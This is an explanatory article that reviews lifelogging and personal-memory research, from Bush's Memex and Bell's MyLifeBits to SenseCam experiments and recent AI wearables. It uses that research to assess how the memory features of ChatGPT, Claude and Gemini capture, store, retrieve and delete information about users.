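# What Lifelogging Research Predicts About AI Assistants That Remember Everything About Their Users

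## Lifelogging, and how AI assistants remember their users

Lifelogging is the automatic, continuous recording of a person's activities, surroundings and documents for later use. A lifelogger might wear a camera that takes several pictures a minute, carry a phone that logs every place they visit, and run software that keeps each web page and email they open. Unlike someone taking photographs or writing a diary, a lifelogger doesn't decide item by item what to keep. Since the 1990s, researchers have built such systems, mostly for use in their own laboratories, and studied whether the records help people remember.

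Personal information management, a neighbouring field, studies how people keep, organise and retrieve their own files, messages and photos. Its subjects are ordinary people, who chose to keep most of what they have, or at least never deleted it.

Both fields are now relevant to AI assistants, which neither had considered. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep information about a user from one conversation to the next and use it in their answers. Like a lifelog, this assistant memory grows with little effort from the user. But software reads it and uses it to reply, and hardly any of the older studies tested a record of that kind.

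### From the Memex to total capture

In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush published "As We May Think", an article about an imaginary machine he called the Memex. *Memory*, a booklet by Microsoft's Socio-Digital Systems research group, describes the Memex as a desk that would hold all of a person's documents and communications, along with a record of what the owner had done with them. Bush never built it, but later software uses this kind of record (when someone wrote a file, who sent it, where it came from) to help people find things again.

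The systems closest to Bush's idea stored only digital objects. Other researchers recorded people away from their desks, first with small devices that tracked their whereabouts and later with wearable cameras and sound recorders.

In their 2009 book *Total Recall*, Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell made the fullest case for recording everything. Bell, a Microsoft engineer, had by then spent years recording his own life. They argued that human memory is fallible, and that nobody can tell in advance which conversation, receipt or face will matter later. Sensors and storage had become so cheap that keeping everything was less trouble than choosing. So people should record as much of their lives as possible and let search software find whatever they turn out to need. Bell and Gemmell called this total capture. The record would include paper and digital documents, email, phone calls, web pages and card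 payments, and could extend to pictures, sound, location and heart rate. Some enthusiasts expected the record to replace parts of biological memory as well as supplement it.

*A Privacy by Design Approach to Lifelogging*, by Gurrin, Albatal and colleagues, includes this aim in its definition of lifelogging, which produces a "permanent, private and unified multimedia record" of the whole of a person's experience. The paper treats personal information management as one part of lifelogging, since it generally concerns only what people do on a computer. The paper's figures support the premise about storage. A wearable camera produced up to 4,000 images a day, and a $100 hard drive at the time could hold six to eight years of them. A full day of sound took up about a gigabyte. Only continuous high-definition video, at more than 32 terabytes a year, was still impractical.

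### What people might want from a record

Cheap storage makes total capture possible, but total capture doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker argued this in 2010, complaining that most lifelogging projects explained at length how to capture and search data but barely mentioned what the user would gain. Their own account of what users could gain starts from the psychology of memory, which treats memory as several abilities that can fail separately.

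Episodic memory is memory for events a person has lived through, such as last Tuesday's lunch. Semantic memory holds facts, such as the capital of Peru or a friend's job, without the details of when or where one learned them. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right time, such as taking a pill or ringing the plumber. Sellen and Whittaker note that people have more trouble remembering what they mean to do than what has already happened, yet almost every lifelogging system dealt with the past.

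According to the Microsoft booklet's summary of the research, people construct a memory each time they recall an event, rather than playing back a recording, and these constructions are often inaccurate and change with circumstances. A photo or a name can start this process, and psychologists call such a prompt a retrieval cue. Places, people and events are stronger cues than dates, which is a problem for the many lifelogging programs that arrange everything by time.

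Someone who sees a photo of themselves at lunch with friends may recall being there, which psychologists call remembering. Or they may only conclude that they must have been there, which is called knowing. An observer can't easily tell which has happened, because in either case the person can say where they ate. Any memory aid that supplies facts can improve knowing without changing remembering, and a test of facts alone won't reveal that remembering stayed the same.

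Sellen and Whittaker distinguish five uses for a record of one's life. Recollecting means thinking back to a particular experience, usually for a practical purpose, such as retracing one's steps to find the keys or working out who someone is by remembering where one met them. Reminiscing means thinking back to past experiences for their own sake, often with other people, as when a family watches old videos. Retrieving means finding a particular document, email or fact. It may involve no recollection, since a keyword search or a look in the likely folder is often enough. Reflecting means looking over the record for patterns or from a new angle. A runner might check months of times to judge their fitness, or a frequent traveller might work out how to shrink their carbon footprint. Remembering intentions means using the record to support prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one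 has planned.

A design that suits one of these uses may be poor for another. Pictures help with recollecting, while retrieving needs fast search across different kinds of data. For remembering intentions, when and where a reminder arrives matters more than its wording. Sellen and Whittaker found that most designers of lifelogging systems focused on recollecting and retrieving, usually without saying so, and neglected reminiscing and reflecting.

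Assistant memory fits the scheme only in part. It helps with retrieving, but the benefit that OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, puts first is that users can pick up where they left off and "spend less time repeating" themselves. These users already know that they are vegetarian or that their camera is a Sony, and the software stores the fact so that it doesn't have to ask. Lifelog designers in 2005 had little reason to plan for this use, and evidence about how well records prompt human recall has little bearing on it.

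Sellen and Whittaker ended with four recommendations for designers. First, designers should be selective and focus on situations where human memory is weak or on the things people most want to remember, because no device captures everything, a vast archive is hard to search, and people sometimes want to forget. Second, they should treat stored data as cues for memory and stop calling it captured experience. Third, they should name the kind of memory a system supports, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it works. Fourth, they should build records that work with human memory rather than replace it, because people consult a record only when it is quick to use and they doubt their own recall.

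Today's assistants follow this advice only partly. They are very selective, but a model chooses what to keep, and the user may see the result only later, if at all. Sellen and Whittaker also wanted systems to provide cues that prompt people's own memories, whereas assistants mostly give finished answers.

### How assistant memory works

An AI assistant uses a language model to compute each reply from the text in its input. A conversation with a user does not change the model, so information from earlier conversations is available in a new one only if other software has saved it and adds it to the input. Companies may separately use the same chats to train future models.

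Remembering a user takes five steps: capture, extraction of facts, storage, retrieval, and insertion into the model's input. For example, a hypothetical user named Ruth asks an assistant in February for a week of dinner ideas. She adds that her vegetarian sister is staying until the end of March, so she wants no meat for now.

Capture means saving the conversation. It covers only what passes through the assistant: typed and spoken chats, uploaded files and, if the user allows it, connected services such as email. If Ruth had mentioned the visit to her mother over the phone instead, or in one of the temporary chats that the companies offer, the assistant would have nothing to carry forward. Capture can also record more than the user intended. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a noise that sounds like "Hey Google" can activate Gemini by accident. Ruth's sister, who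 may never have opened the app, is now in its records too. Privacy researchers call her a bystander, a person recorded by someone else's device without having chosen to use it.

Next, a model reads the conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. A careful note on Ruth's remark would include that her vegetarian sister is staying until 31 March and that Ruth wants dinners without meat until then. A poor note might read "prefers vegetarian food", which attributes the sister's diet to Ruth and treats a two-month arrangement as a lasting preference. Or the model might treat the remark as small talk and write nothing.

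Company rules also affect extraction. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude stores only if the user has switched on memory for sensitive topics. If Ruth had such an allergy, the assistant would by default store her sister's taste in dinners but not the allergy, even though gluten could make Ruth ill.

Products differ in when they write memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how this changed in ChatGPT. The first version, launched in April 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and needed a strong signal, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It often missed things the user mentioned in passing. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that assembles memories from many past chats without a request. The June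 2026 system is built on that process. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude used to summarise conversations once a day and now saves topics while the user is still chatting. Saving a fact immediately makes it available to the next conversation, while writing memories later allows the software to compare what a user said in March with what they said in May.

An assistant may store what it extracts as a list of separate notes, a set of short topic files, or one running summary. A user profile is a summary of a user's facts, habits and preferences that an assistant writes from past data. Even if the assistant extracts Ruth's remark carefully, it could lose the words "until 31 March" each time it rewrites the summary. Separate notes avoid this problem but pile up. OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, that its older saved memories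 could contradict one another and left users to manage the updates by hand.

Stored facts also become outdated, even when the system makes no error. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and later, back home in California, asks for takeaway that is still open. The old system offers restaurants in Singapore. The new one is meant to revise "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. It did substantially better than its predecessors on OpenAI's tests of questions where the passage of time changes the right answer. It can do this for Ruth if the note kept its end date, but not if the note says only "prefers vegetarian food".

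Retrieval is the choice of what to fetch for the question at hand. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Before replying, the model issues a command to view its memory directory, and the application that holds the files responds. Claude also searches old conversations by retrieval-augmented generation, which looks for stored passages related to a request and gives them to the model along with it. ChatGPT goes through a user's history only when context seems likely to improve the response. Suppose Ruth asks in June for a restaurant for her father's seventieth birthday. The software fetches the note about food because it looks relevant. In November her sister Anna comes back, and Ruth asks for "the sort of thing we ate when Anna was here". If the note never recorded Anna's name, the search may well miss it.

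Insertion puts the fetched text into the model's input beside the question. Ruth does not see this text, only a reply that recommends four vegetarian restaurants to a man who likes steak. The model could also fail to apply a correct note that is in its input. OpenAI adds that memory can shape the queries ChatGPT sends to a search engine, such as by including dietary preferences in a restaurant search. The mistaken note could then change the query itself, and the steakhouse would never appear in the results. The new conversation about vegetarian restaurants also goes into the history, where the next round of extraction may treat it as further evidence of Ruth's tastes.

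A retrieval failure is usually the least serious of these, since the original chat still exists and a better-worded question may find it. Errors in extraction and storage last longer because they produce a plausible sentence that no longer shows where it came from.

### What the main assistants keep in late 2026

The three companies describe their products in help pages, such as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and the products differ more in their default settings than in their marketing.

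| | ChatGPT, according to OpenAI | Claude, according to Anthropic | Gemini, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Features and controls vary by plan, region and workspace | On by default for Free, Pro and Max plans; off for Team and Enterprise until an owner enables it | Depends on eligibility and settings |
| Material it draws on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Saved topics; on paid plans, also searches of past chats | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected apps |
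| Sensitive subjects | May appear in memory if the user shares them | Stays out of health, religion, politics and similar topics unless the user opts in | May use sensitive information from chats |
| What the user can inspect | A summary, and a list of sources under some answers | Every saved topic, and citations to past chats | A memory summary, for eligible users |

ChatGPT and Claude differ less on sensitive subjects than they appear to, because OpenAI also trains ChatGPT not to save details such as health information unless the user asks. Claude's rules are stricter in one respect, since they forbid it from saving government identity numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status even on request.

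Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it extended the feature to all users in Canada. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) reports that the feature began to reach free users around the world in February 2026. For people under European Union or United Kingdom data protection law, though, Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory. Users must opt in to Personal Intelligence, a separate feature that connects Gemini to their Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data.

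Assistants differ in how much of their memory they let users see. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini's new summary, which arrived in November, sorts details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and lets users edit or remove them and look through past changes. Google officially offers the summary to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. Anthropic states that its list shows everything in Claude's saved memory. OpenAI doesn't promise this for ChatGPT. Its summary is a "high-level view" that may leave out details, and the sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Ruth could find nothing about vegetarians in her ChatGPT summary and still get the wrong restaurant suggestions.

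Deleting the remark takes more work than making it. In ChatGPT she may have to remove the saved memory, the chat in which she made the remark, any mention in the summary, and any file or connected app that repeats it. The "Don't mention this again" button leaves the original in place. In Claude, deleting the chat does not delete the memories that came from it, so she needs to remove the topic as well. Anthropic's older system did drop material from the summary when the conversation it came from was deleted, so a long-standing user could easily assume that this still happens. In Gemini she can delete the chat to stop it from personalising answers. But if she has connected Gmail and once emailed her sister about the menu, Google tells users to delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app, because either source could supply it again.

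### Five differences between a lifelog and an assistant

An AI assistant can answer plain questions about a user's records. A Gemini user who has connected their accounts can type "What did I search for last month?" Gurrin and colleagues describe one of the best-known early lifelog browsers, from 2006, which required more work. It divided a day of more than 3,000 pictures into events, and the owner opened an event to look through a hundred or so images. Much of the older research measured how often people consult a record when doing so takes effort, so those frequencies may no longer hold now that most of the effort is gone. But easier access gives no reason to expect better effects on a person's own memory once they have the answer.

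An AI assistant also interprets the record. Earlier systems did a little of this, since the 2006 browser ranked events by importance, but a lifelogging camera did not turn a photo of a plate of lentils into the note "prefers vegetarian food". Google offers users "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", which are conclusions the users never stated and might dispute. People looking through old photos can judge the evidence for themselves, whereas a profile gives them the software's interpretation. Studies of complete but neglected archives give little idea of how people cope with a record that is fluent and partly wrong.

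Assistants bring up stored material unasked, whereas a lifelog's owner has to go looking for it. That makes a lifelog nearly useless for remembering intentions, because the person has forgotten to look. Gemini refers to earlier conversations without the user having to mention them, and Google's help pages now include instructions for a "daily brief". Such features could help people remember intentions, the use that lifelogging neglected most. They could also bring back things a person had put away on purpose. In the household interviews that the Microsoft booklet reports, a young woman kept painful letters from her mother because they mattered, but stored them out of sight. An assistant with access to her email would need to distinguish the messages she wants to see from those she only wants to keep.

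An assistant can also act for its user. Claude's memory carries over from chat to Cowork, the product's mode for longer tasks, so when a user asks for an update to their manager, the draft will already suit the manager's tastes. Gemini can operate a web browser, place orders, and on some phones call a restaurant to book a table. Google warns that Gemini may make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely. A mistaken entry in a lifelog could mislead only someone who read it, usually the owner, who had been present for the events it recorded. An assistant can act on Ruth's mistaken note and book a table for eight at a vegetarian restaurant. Lifelogging research offers little guidance on this risk because lifelogs did not act for their owners.

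Finally, a company usually holds the record. Gurrin and colleagues defined lifelogging as something a person does for their own benefit, with a private archive, and distinguished it from the mass collection of data by web companies. Assistant memory has features of both. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. Gemini users long had to contribute to training if they wanted to keep a history, but *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that this is no longer required. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements, and that it will tell users if this changes. By default it deletes saved activity after 18 months. However, human reviewers read a subset of chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, detached from the user's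 account, even if the user deletes the original. If Ruth's dinner plans were in one of those chats, a copy that she could not delete would remain after she cleared her history.

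## People and products that tried to record everything

Few people have lived with a near-complete record of their own lives, and most of those who did had built the equipment. In *Socio-technical lifelogging*, Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues (2012) described an "uptake paradox" in which the technology was feasible but hardly anyone used it, even in research laboratories. Some wearable recorders had existed for almost 30 years by then. They listed cost, complexity, unsolved technical problems and ethical worries as possible reasons, and added that designers had no principles for deciding what to build and why.

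These explanations lead to different predictions for AI assistants. If people avoided lifelogs because the equipment was expensive and awkward, assistants should do much better. If the records were not worth much to their owners, easier access will help less.

### Gordon Bell and MyLifeBits

Gordon Bell's project began as an attempt to get rid of paper. *MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) reports that he first scanned his documents and sorted more than 30,000 items into about 1,500 folders, which he searched mainly by name. As the collection grew, the folders became overwhelming. In late 2001 Gemmell, Bell and Lueder began building a database, also called MyLifeBits, to replace them. It saved every web page visited, every instant message and every phone call, logged mouse and keyboard activity, and linked items by time, place and person.

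By November 2005 Bell's store held 245,371 items and took up 107.6 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary phone today. More than 97,000 of the items were emails, which used only 0.3 gigabytes, and about 71,000 were web pages. Videos filled more than half of the space, though there were only 1,303 of them.

The team gave examples of real searches that the system had answered. Someone found the title of a book from an email or an invoice, and identified a tile from an old home renovation by looking up the contractor's paperwork. Someone else remembered a distant colleague's name by searching all the correspondence about "storage". In another case, someone used a caller's name to find the time of a phone call, then used the time to find a web page that had been open during the call.

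All of these searches relied on messages, documents, web pages or phone calls, and none used pictures from the SenseCam, the automatic camera that Bell wore around his neck. The camera was a recent addition, so its pictures may have proved useful later. The paper's main example of searching by location, finding a document by recalling that you read it in Boston, is hypothetical. The benefits the team reported after five years came mostly from the part of the record that most resembles an ordinary email archive.

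Gemmell and colleagues were still enthusiastic. They found the record freeing and reassuring, and wrote that they never regretted capturing something but often regretted not capturing more. One of them lost four months of saved web pages when a hard drive failed, and took it as a severe emotional blow. Months later he was still looking for pages in the archive before realising that they were gone. His searches are better evidence of the record's value than the team's general praise, because they show that he used it out of habit during ordinary work. But this is one person's experience, and he had helped to build the system.

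The paper also conceded that the collection was too large for its owner to remember everything in it, so he would never search for much of it. To address this, the team added a screensaver that showed random photos and short video clips. They called it the system's "killer app", although they had built the system around search. Before they had the screensaver, they almost never watched the videos. When it ran in a family room, children guessed what would come up next and added comments.

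Search failed here because people search only for things they know they have. An assistant that brings up old material unasked avoids this problem, as the screensaver did. But the material an assistant chooses may change the advice it gives, whereas a family can ignore a random holiday photo.

MyLifeBits also needed a lot of upkeep. Text search was not enough, because many items could be found only by some other attribute, such as who was in a photo. The team tried to make labelling easier but admitted that they were still asking the user to be a filing clerk. Today's language models can do much of this work, which removes one of the project's clearest obstacles.

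Bell gave different reasons for stopping at different times. In a blog post for the Morgan Library & Museum in New York, he wrote that the research project ended in 2007 because Microsoft dropped the database that the team needed from its product plans. CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016) reported that he no longer wore the camera and quoted him as saying that lifelogging "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life". He also thought that he had started too early, when batteries, storage and artificial intelligence were not good enough and terabytes of personal data were hard to manage. He added that people now had smartphones, which he considered a version of Bush's Memex.

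Bell's remark about value deserves some weight because he had every reason to find the practice worthwhile. He had custom software and colleagues to maintain it, and he had co-written a book in favour of total capture. He had not lost faith in personal records altogether, since at the time of the interview he was advising and investing in Digi.me, a company whose software gathered people's social media posts into one collection. He gave up the effort of wearing a special camera and running a special archive, since his phone already recorded a good deal without either.

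### Steve Mann's wearable cameras

Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, kept going much longer. The university's *Meet Steve Mann, father of wearable computing*, published when Google was promoting its Glass headset, credits him with 35 years of testing such devices on himself. He was still wearing one in December 2017, an eyeglass he said was about 19 years old, when he was interviewed for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Steve Mann* (2017).

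The device, called an EyeTap, works as if a camera and a display were inside the wearer's eye. It can capture what the wearer sees and change the view before it reaches the eye, so it can serve as a seeing aid. The wearer gets some benefit immediately, even if they never look at a recording.

This makes Mann a weak example of the value of a lifelog, though people often mention him alongside Bell. His persistence shows that at least one highly motivated person can live with a wearable camera for decades, but not how often he looked back at his recordings. If anything, his case suggests that people will put up with a recording device for longer when it is also useful in the moment. AI assistants have this advantage, since people open them to get an answer and the record builds up as a by-product.

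### iRemember and its author's conversations

Sunil Vemuri, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, recorded sound instead of pictures. His system, iRemember, recorded conversations on a handheld computer, transcribed them, and let him search them. *Personal long-term memory aids* describes how he recorded events in his life over two and a half years. He collected more than 360 conversations totaling 78 hours, or a little over half an hour a week. He missed others because the software sometimes crashed or he had left the device charging, and because several times a week he felt too uncomfortable to ask for permission.

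Vemuri never used most of what he recorded, but he did use recordings of conversations with his academic advisers shortly before a deadline. They commented on drafts faster than he could write, he could not always read his own handwriting, and the advisers were often too busy to repeat themselves. Another student with access to iRemember chose to record only advisers. This student often did not play the recordings back, but liked knowing they were there.

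*iRemember* (Vemuri, Schmandt and Bender, 2006) then tested whether the recordings could help other people. Over two years, Vemuri had recorded 45 to 58 conversations with each of three colleagues, who had no access to the recordings during that time. He listened to every recording and wrote questions about details he expected the colleagues to have forgotten, such as what he had told them to do before visiting the Getty Museum. The colleagues first tried to answer from memory, then searched the recordings if they could not.

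They attempted 56 questions. They already knew 7 of the answers, found 29 with the software, and failed to find the other 20. So iRemember resolved about 59% of the 49 real memory lapses. The rate was almost the same whether the person remembered having the conversation (16 of 27) or not (13 of 22). Successful searches usually took four to six minutes. Most of the failures involved conversations more than a year old, and people who could narrow the date down to a month or two tended to do better. One colleague looked up a conference's dates online because he remembered that the conversation took place soon after it.

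The transcripts' word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was about 70% for the person nearest the microphone and about 100% for everyone else. Modern speech recognition would make far fewer errors, so in this respect the study understates how useful such a record could be now.

In other respects the test was easy. Vemuri chose questions whose answers he knew were in the recordings, and searching for words from the question was enough to answer about 90% of them. The participants had few conversations to look through, and all three were expert computer users who sympathised with the project. They could also use their own email and the web, but nobody measured how well they would have done with those alone.

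The test shows that people can find a forgotten detail in a messy record when someone gives them a reason to look. Vemuri and colleagues acknowledged that it cannot measure how often people would have such a reason. Vemuri's own habits are better evidence of that, though they come from only one person. He found a record of conversations very useful in one kind of situation and rarely used it otherwise. *Re-thinking Lifelogging* (Kalnikaite, 2009) reports something similar with lectures. In longer trials, people went to particular parts of a recording rather than listening to all of it, and did not use recordings as a substitute for their own memory.

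### The devices that companies sold

Commercial products offer different evidence because their buyers had not built them. Business Insider's *This Microsoft legend has a mind-blowing theory* named the Narrative Clip, a small camera that took a picture every 30 seconds, as one of the most popular lifelogging cameras of the mid-2010s. Its Swedish maker announced in 2016 that it was closing. Digital Trends looked back at how companies promoted lifelogging in 2014 and found that the data had ended up scattered across services and that the promised personal growth had not arrived.

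The next wave of devices came with language models. Humane, an American start-up, began selling its AI Pin in 2024 for $699 plus a monthly fee. It was a voice assistant with a camera, worn on the chest, and reviewers complained that it was slow and ran hot. In February 2025 the computer maker HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month. The AI Pin did not record continuously, although people often list it among failed memory devices, so its failure is better evidence of how hard it is to replace a phone than of the value of a record.

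Rewind came much closer to recording everything. Released in 2022 for Apple computers, it recorded whatever appeared on the screen and let its owner search the recordings. Its maker renamed itself Limitless in 2024 and brought out a $99 pendant that recorded conversations. Meta bought Limitless in December 2025, and Limitless then stopped selling the pendant and wound down the Rewind app. The purchase doesn't show that customers had lost interest.

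Bee, a wristband that listens to its owner's conversations, has had a better outcome so far. Oreskovic (2025), in *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, reported Amazon's purchase of the company in July 2025. The device then cost $49.99 plus $19 a month, and Bee's policy was not to save the audio, according to iClarified. Retail Systems' *Amazon to acquire AI startup Bee* reported that the device transcribed conversations unless the wearer muted it. It also reported that Amazon had dropped its Halo health wristbands in 2023 as part of wider cuts to experimental hardware.

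Amazon introduced two successors to Bee in October 2026, according to Rao's *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (2026). The Bee Frontier, a band, was already on sale, while the Bee Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone, had no release date. Free Press Journal's *Amazon Launches Bee Frontier And Bee Eclipse AI Devices* (2026) reports that they cost $74.99 and $99.99 respectively and turn conversations into summaries, tasks and reminders, among other things. In a statement Amazon published, Bee's team called the product a natural complement to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

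The Looki L1 is the current device most like Bell's camera. It hangs around the neck and records snippets of the day, which an app turns into video diaries and comic strips. The figures here come from the company, as reported in *半年融两轮，Looki再获数亿元融资，这款AI吊坠相机要冲击10万销量* (2026) on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网. The L1 went on sale internationally in August 2025 for $199 and in China that December for 1,499 yuan. The first 3,000 sold out quickly, and sales had reached nearly 10,000 by January 2026. The company raised more than $20 million that month and several hundred million yuan in July, and lifetime shipments are expected to reach 100,000.

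According to the same report, daily use rose from 6.2 hours soon after the launch to 7.2 hours in 2026. But a camera worn around the neck can add hours of use without its owner looking at a recording, so a count of how often people went back to old recordings would be more informative.

Sun Yang, Looki's chief executive, has said the appeal is that the user does nothing and the next day receives something unexpected and fun, a description that also fits the MyLifeBits screensaver. Reviewers have had mixed experiences. Jones (2026), in *The Looki L1 wearable AI device turned my daily life*, wore the camera during two weeks of workdays. Lucia (2026), in *Do you really need an AI wearable to remember every moment?*, enjoyed seeing his lunch as a comic strip and found the device's advice on his diet useful, while another reviewer got some recap videos too short to be worth watching. Someone can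 enjoy the novelty within two weeks, but will not yet have forgotten much that they would later want back.

Several of the devices on sale in late 2026 record only sound. Besides Bee, Lucia names Plaud's NotePin S, which turns meetings into transcripts and notes, and Omi, a pendant that makes conversations searchable. Large companies are still entering the market. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* (2026) reported in September that Meta had announced a handheld device built around its AI agent.

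The commercial record does not show that people have rejected these products for good, because companies also close when they run out of money, and acquirers shut down products that people still use. On the other hand, even a camera that became popular online sold only around 10,000 units in five months, which is tiny compared with the number of people who use AI assistants.

### Why people stop tracking themselves

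Studies of fitness trackers and similar tools reveal more about individual motives. In 2016 Daniel Epstein and colleagues published a survey, with 12 follow-up interviews, of what happened after 193 people stopped tracking their physical activity, spending or location. Some had found collecting the data too much work, or disliked having or sharing it. Some distrusted its accuracy or were uncomfortable with what it revealed. Others stopped because their circumstances had changed, or because they had learned enough.

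A year earlier, James Clawson and colleagues had analysed about 1,600 advertisements in which Americans offered health-tracking devices for sale on Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Some sellers no longer needed their device because they had reached their goal. The study cannot show how common such successes are, because it leaves out people who stopped using a tracker but did not advertise it. But it does show that people may give up a tracker because it has worked.

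Someone who has tracked their spending for six months may know where the money goes. They can then stop tracking and keep the benefit, because they only need to learn the pattern once. Sellen and Whittaker call this use of a record "reflecting."

The same explanation works less well for retrieving. However much people learn from a box of invoices, they will still need the one that identifies a broken tile ten years later. People who abandon a record they meant to search are more likely to have found it too much work to maintain or to have needed it too rarely. Bell complained of both, so we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

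### Does memory without a device escape the problem?

Some observers expected AI to rescue lifelogging. Computerworld's *Lifelogging is dying, right?* argued that most people already produced enough data for an excellent lifelog and lacked only a way to retrieve a particular memory on command. It predicted that search and virtual assistants would provide one. CIO gave the example of asking an assistant for the name of a London restaurant one had enjoyed a few years before.

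Assistants with access to a person's email and search history can now try to answer such questions. They also avoid most of the inconvenience that put people off earlier systems. The user has nothing to wear or charge, does no filing, and doesn't have to remember to search. Memory is often on by default, too. So it is very likely that many more people will have an assistant with memory than ever had a lifelog.

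It is much less certain that users will value an assistant's memory. There seem to be no public figures for how many users keep it switched on, and even a very high share would be hard to interpret. People who wore a camera every day had decided to do so, but people tend to leave default settings alone, and some may not know that this one exists.

The countries where Google has to ask for consent offer a better comparison. If most users there agree to a memory feature once they understand what it does, that would be evidence of demand, though the wording of the request would affect the result. Companies could also turn memory off for a random group of willing users and see whether they ask for it back. This would be a deliberate version of what happened to one MyLifeBits researcher, who lost his web pages when a hard drive failed.

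When Bell grew tired of his camera, he took it off, and that part of the record stopped growing. But someone who loses interest in an assistant's memory will probably keep using the assistant, so the record will continue to grow and shape the replies without anyone checking it.

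## Experiments on whether a record helps people remember

Bell and Vemuri could describe occasions when a record had helped them, but neither knew how much he would have remembered without it. To find out, researchers have to compare how well a person remembers recorded and unrecorded days, or what the person recalls before and after looking at the record. Most such experiments have used SenseCam, the automatic camera that Bell wore around his neck.

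Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, built the first SenseCam in 2003. *SenseCam* (Hodges, Berry and Wood, 2011) traces the idea to the black box recorders in aeroplanes. The camera has a wide-angle lens but no viewfinder, so the wearer can't frame a shot. By default it takes a picture every 30 seconds, plus extra ones when the light changes sharply or a heat sensor detects someone passing in front. A privacy button stops it for about four minutes. The wearer later views the pictures on a computer, either slowly or at twelve a second, which gets through eight hours in about a minute and a half.

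Microsoft gave roughly 300 of these cameras to researchers and clinicians. That helps explain why so much of the evidence on digital memory aids concerns low-resolution pictures rather than the written notes that AI assistants keep.

### Two days of pictures, tested for four months

Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) recruited 19 undergraduates aged 18 to 22 for *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* The researchers chose healthy young people because enthusiasts claimed that lifelogging would help everyone. Each student wore a SenseCam from 10am to 6pm on two consecutive days, and the days just before and after, without a camera, served as controls. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day. The students also had to press the shutter at least 40 times a day, as if making a visual journal.

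The researchers tested students' memory of one camera day and one control day after about three days, and of the other two days after about ten. For each half-day, students first had two minutes to write down what had happened, where, when and with whom. They marked each event "remember", "know" or "guess", using "know" for events they had only inferred, such as a music lesson they always had on Tuesdays.

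The student then put ten shuffled pictures in order. For a camera day, these were the student's own pictures. For a control day, they came from another student who had worn a camera that day. Finally, the student had two more minutes to add events. The researchers compared the events students added after seeing their own pictures with those they added after seeing someone else's, because extra time and a few pictures of university life might help anyone think of something new.

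Four students gave incomplete answers, which left 15. Ten of them came back after four months, and the main results concern those ten.

Seeing their own pictures led students to add more "remember" events than seeing another student's pictures did. They could also put their own pictures in order much better than chance, but not the other student's. The pictures alone didn't reveal the order, so the students must have used something they knew about their own lives. They recognised more than 80% of their own pictures, with no detectable decline over four months.

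Pictures taken automatically prompted more "remember" events than pictures the students chose to take, the opposite of what Sellen and colleagues had expected. One explanation is that people photograph the moments they would remember anyway, so those pictures add little. Taking a photo might also weaken memory for the event, though the students remembered rather well the occasions when they took one. The result is the best experimental support for total capture, and it counts against any system that keeps only what seems important at the time, as an assistant's memory does.

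Even before they saw any pictures, students remembered more events from camera days than from control days, and the gap widened with time. After four months they remembered almost nothing from the control days. Wearing a strange device around campus had made the camera days memorable, because people commented on it and funny things happened. The camera's novelty may therefore also explain some of the events that students added after seeing their pictures. Sellen and colleagues recommended that future experimenters have people wear the camera on control days too. An assistant that saves notes in the background is unlikely to make a day more memorable in this way.

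The researchers could score the order of the pictures against the camera's clock, but they also had to take the students' word that the events they reported, such as lunch with Mark and Sue, had happened.

### Did the benefit fade?

In their 2010 critique of lifelogging, Sellen and Whittaker wrote that the pictures' ability to help people recollect fell rapidly after only three months in this experiment. Whittaker and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence that simple picture logs don't improve everyday recall in the long term. Both statements are stronger than the statistics in the original paper support.

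The number of "remember" events that students added after seeing pictures fell over the three tests, but the fall only approached significance (p < 0.07). Researchers usually call an effect significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time. The result also combined the students' own pictures with other people's. If the benefit of their own pictures had faded faster or slower than the benefit of a stranger's, the analysis would have shown an interaction between time and whose pictures they saw, but there was none. When Sellen and colleagues analysed the camera days alone, they found no significant effect of time. In 2007 they offered the decline only as a conjecture, based on two roughly parallel lines in a graph.

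The experiment also did not show that the benefit lasts. With only ten participants, it could detect only a large change. At four months, the students also looked at pictures they had already seen in an earlier test, which could have helped preserve the memories. The experiment did not measure how well a picture prompts recollection after ten years, and an assistant's record could easily last that long.

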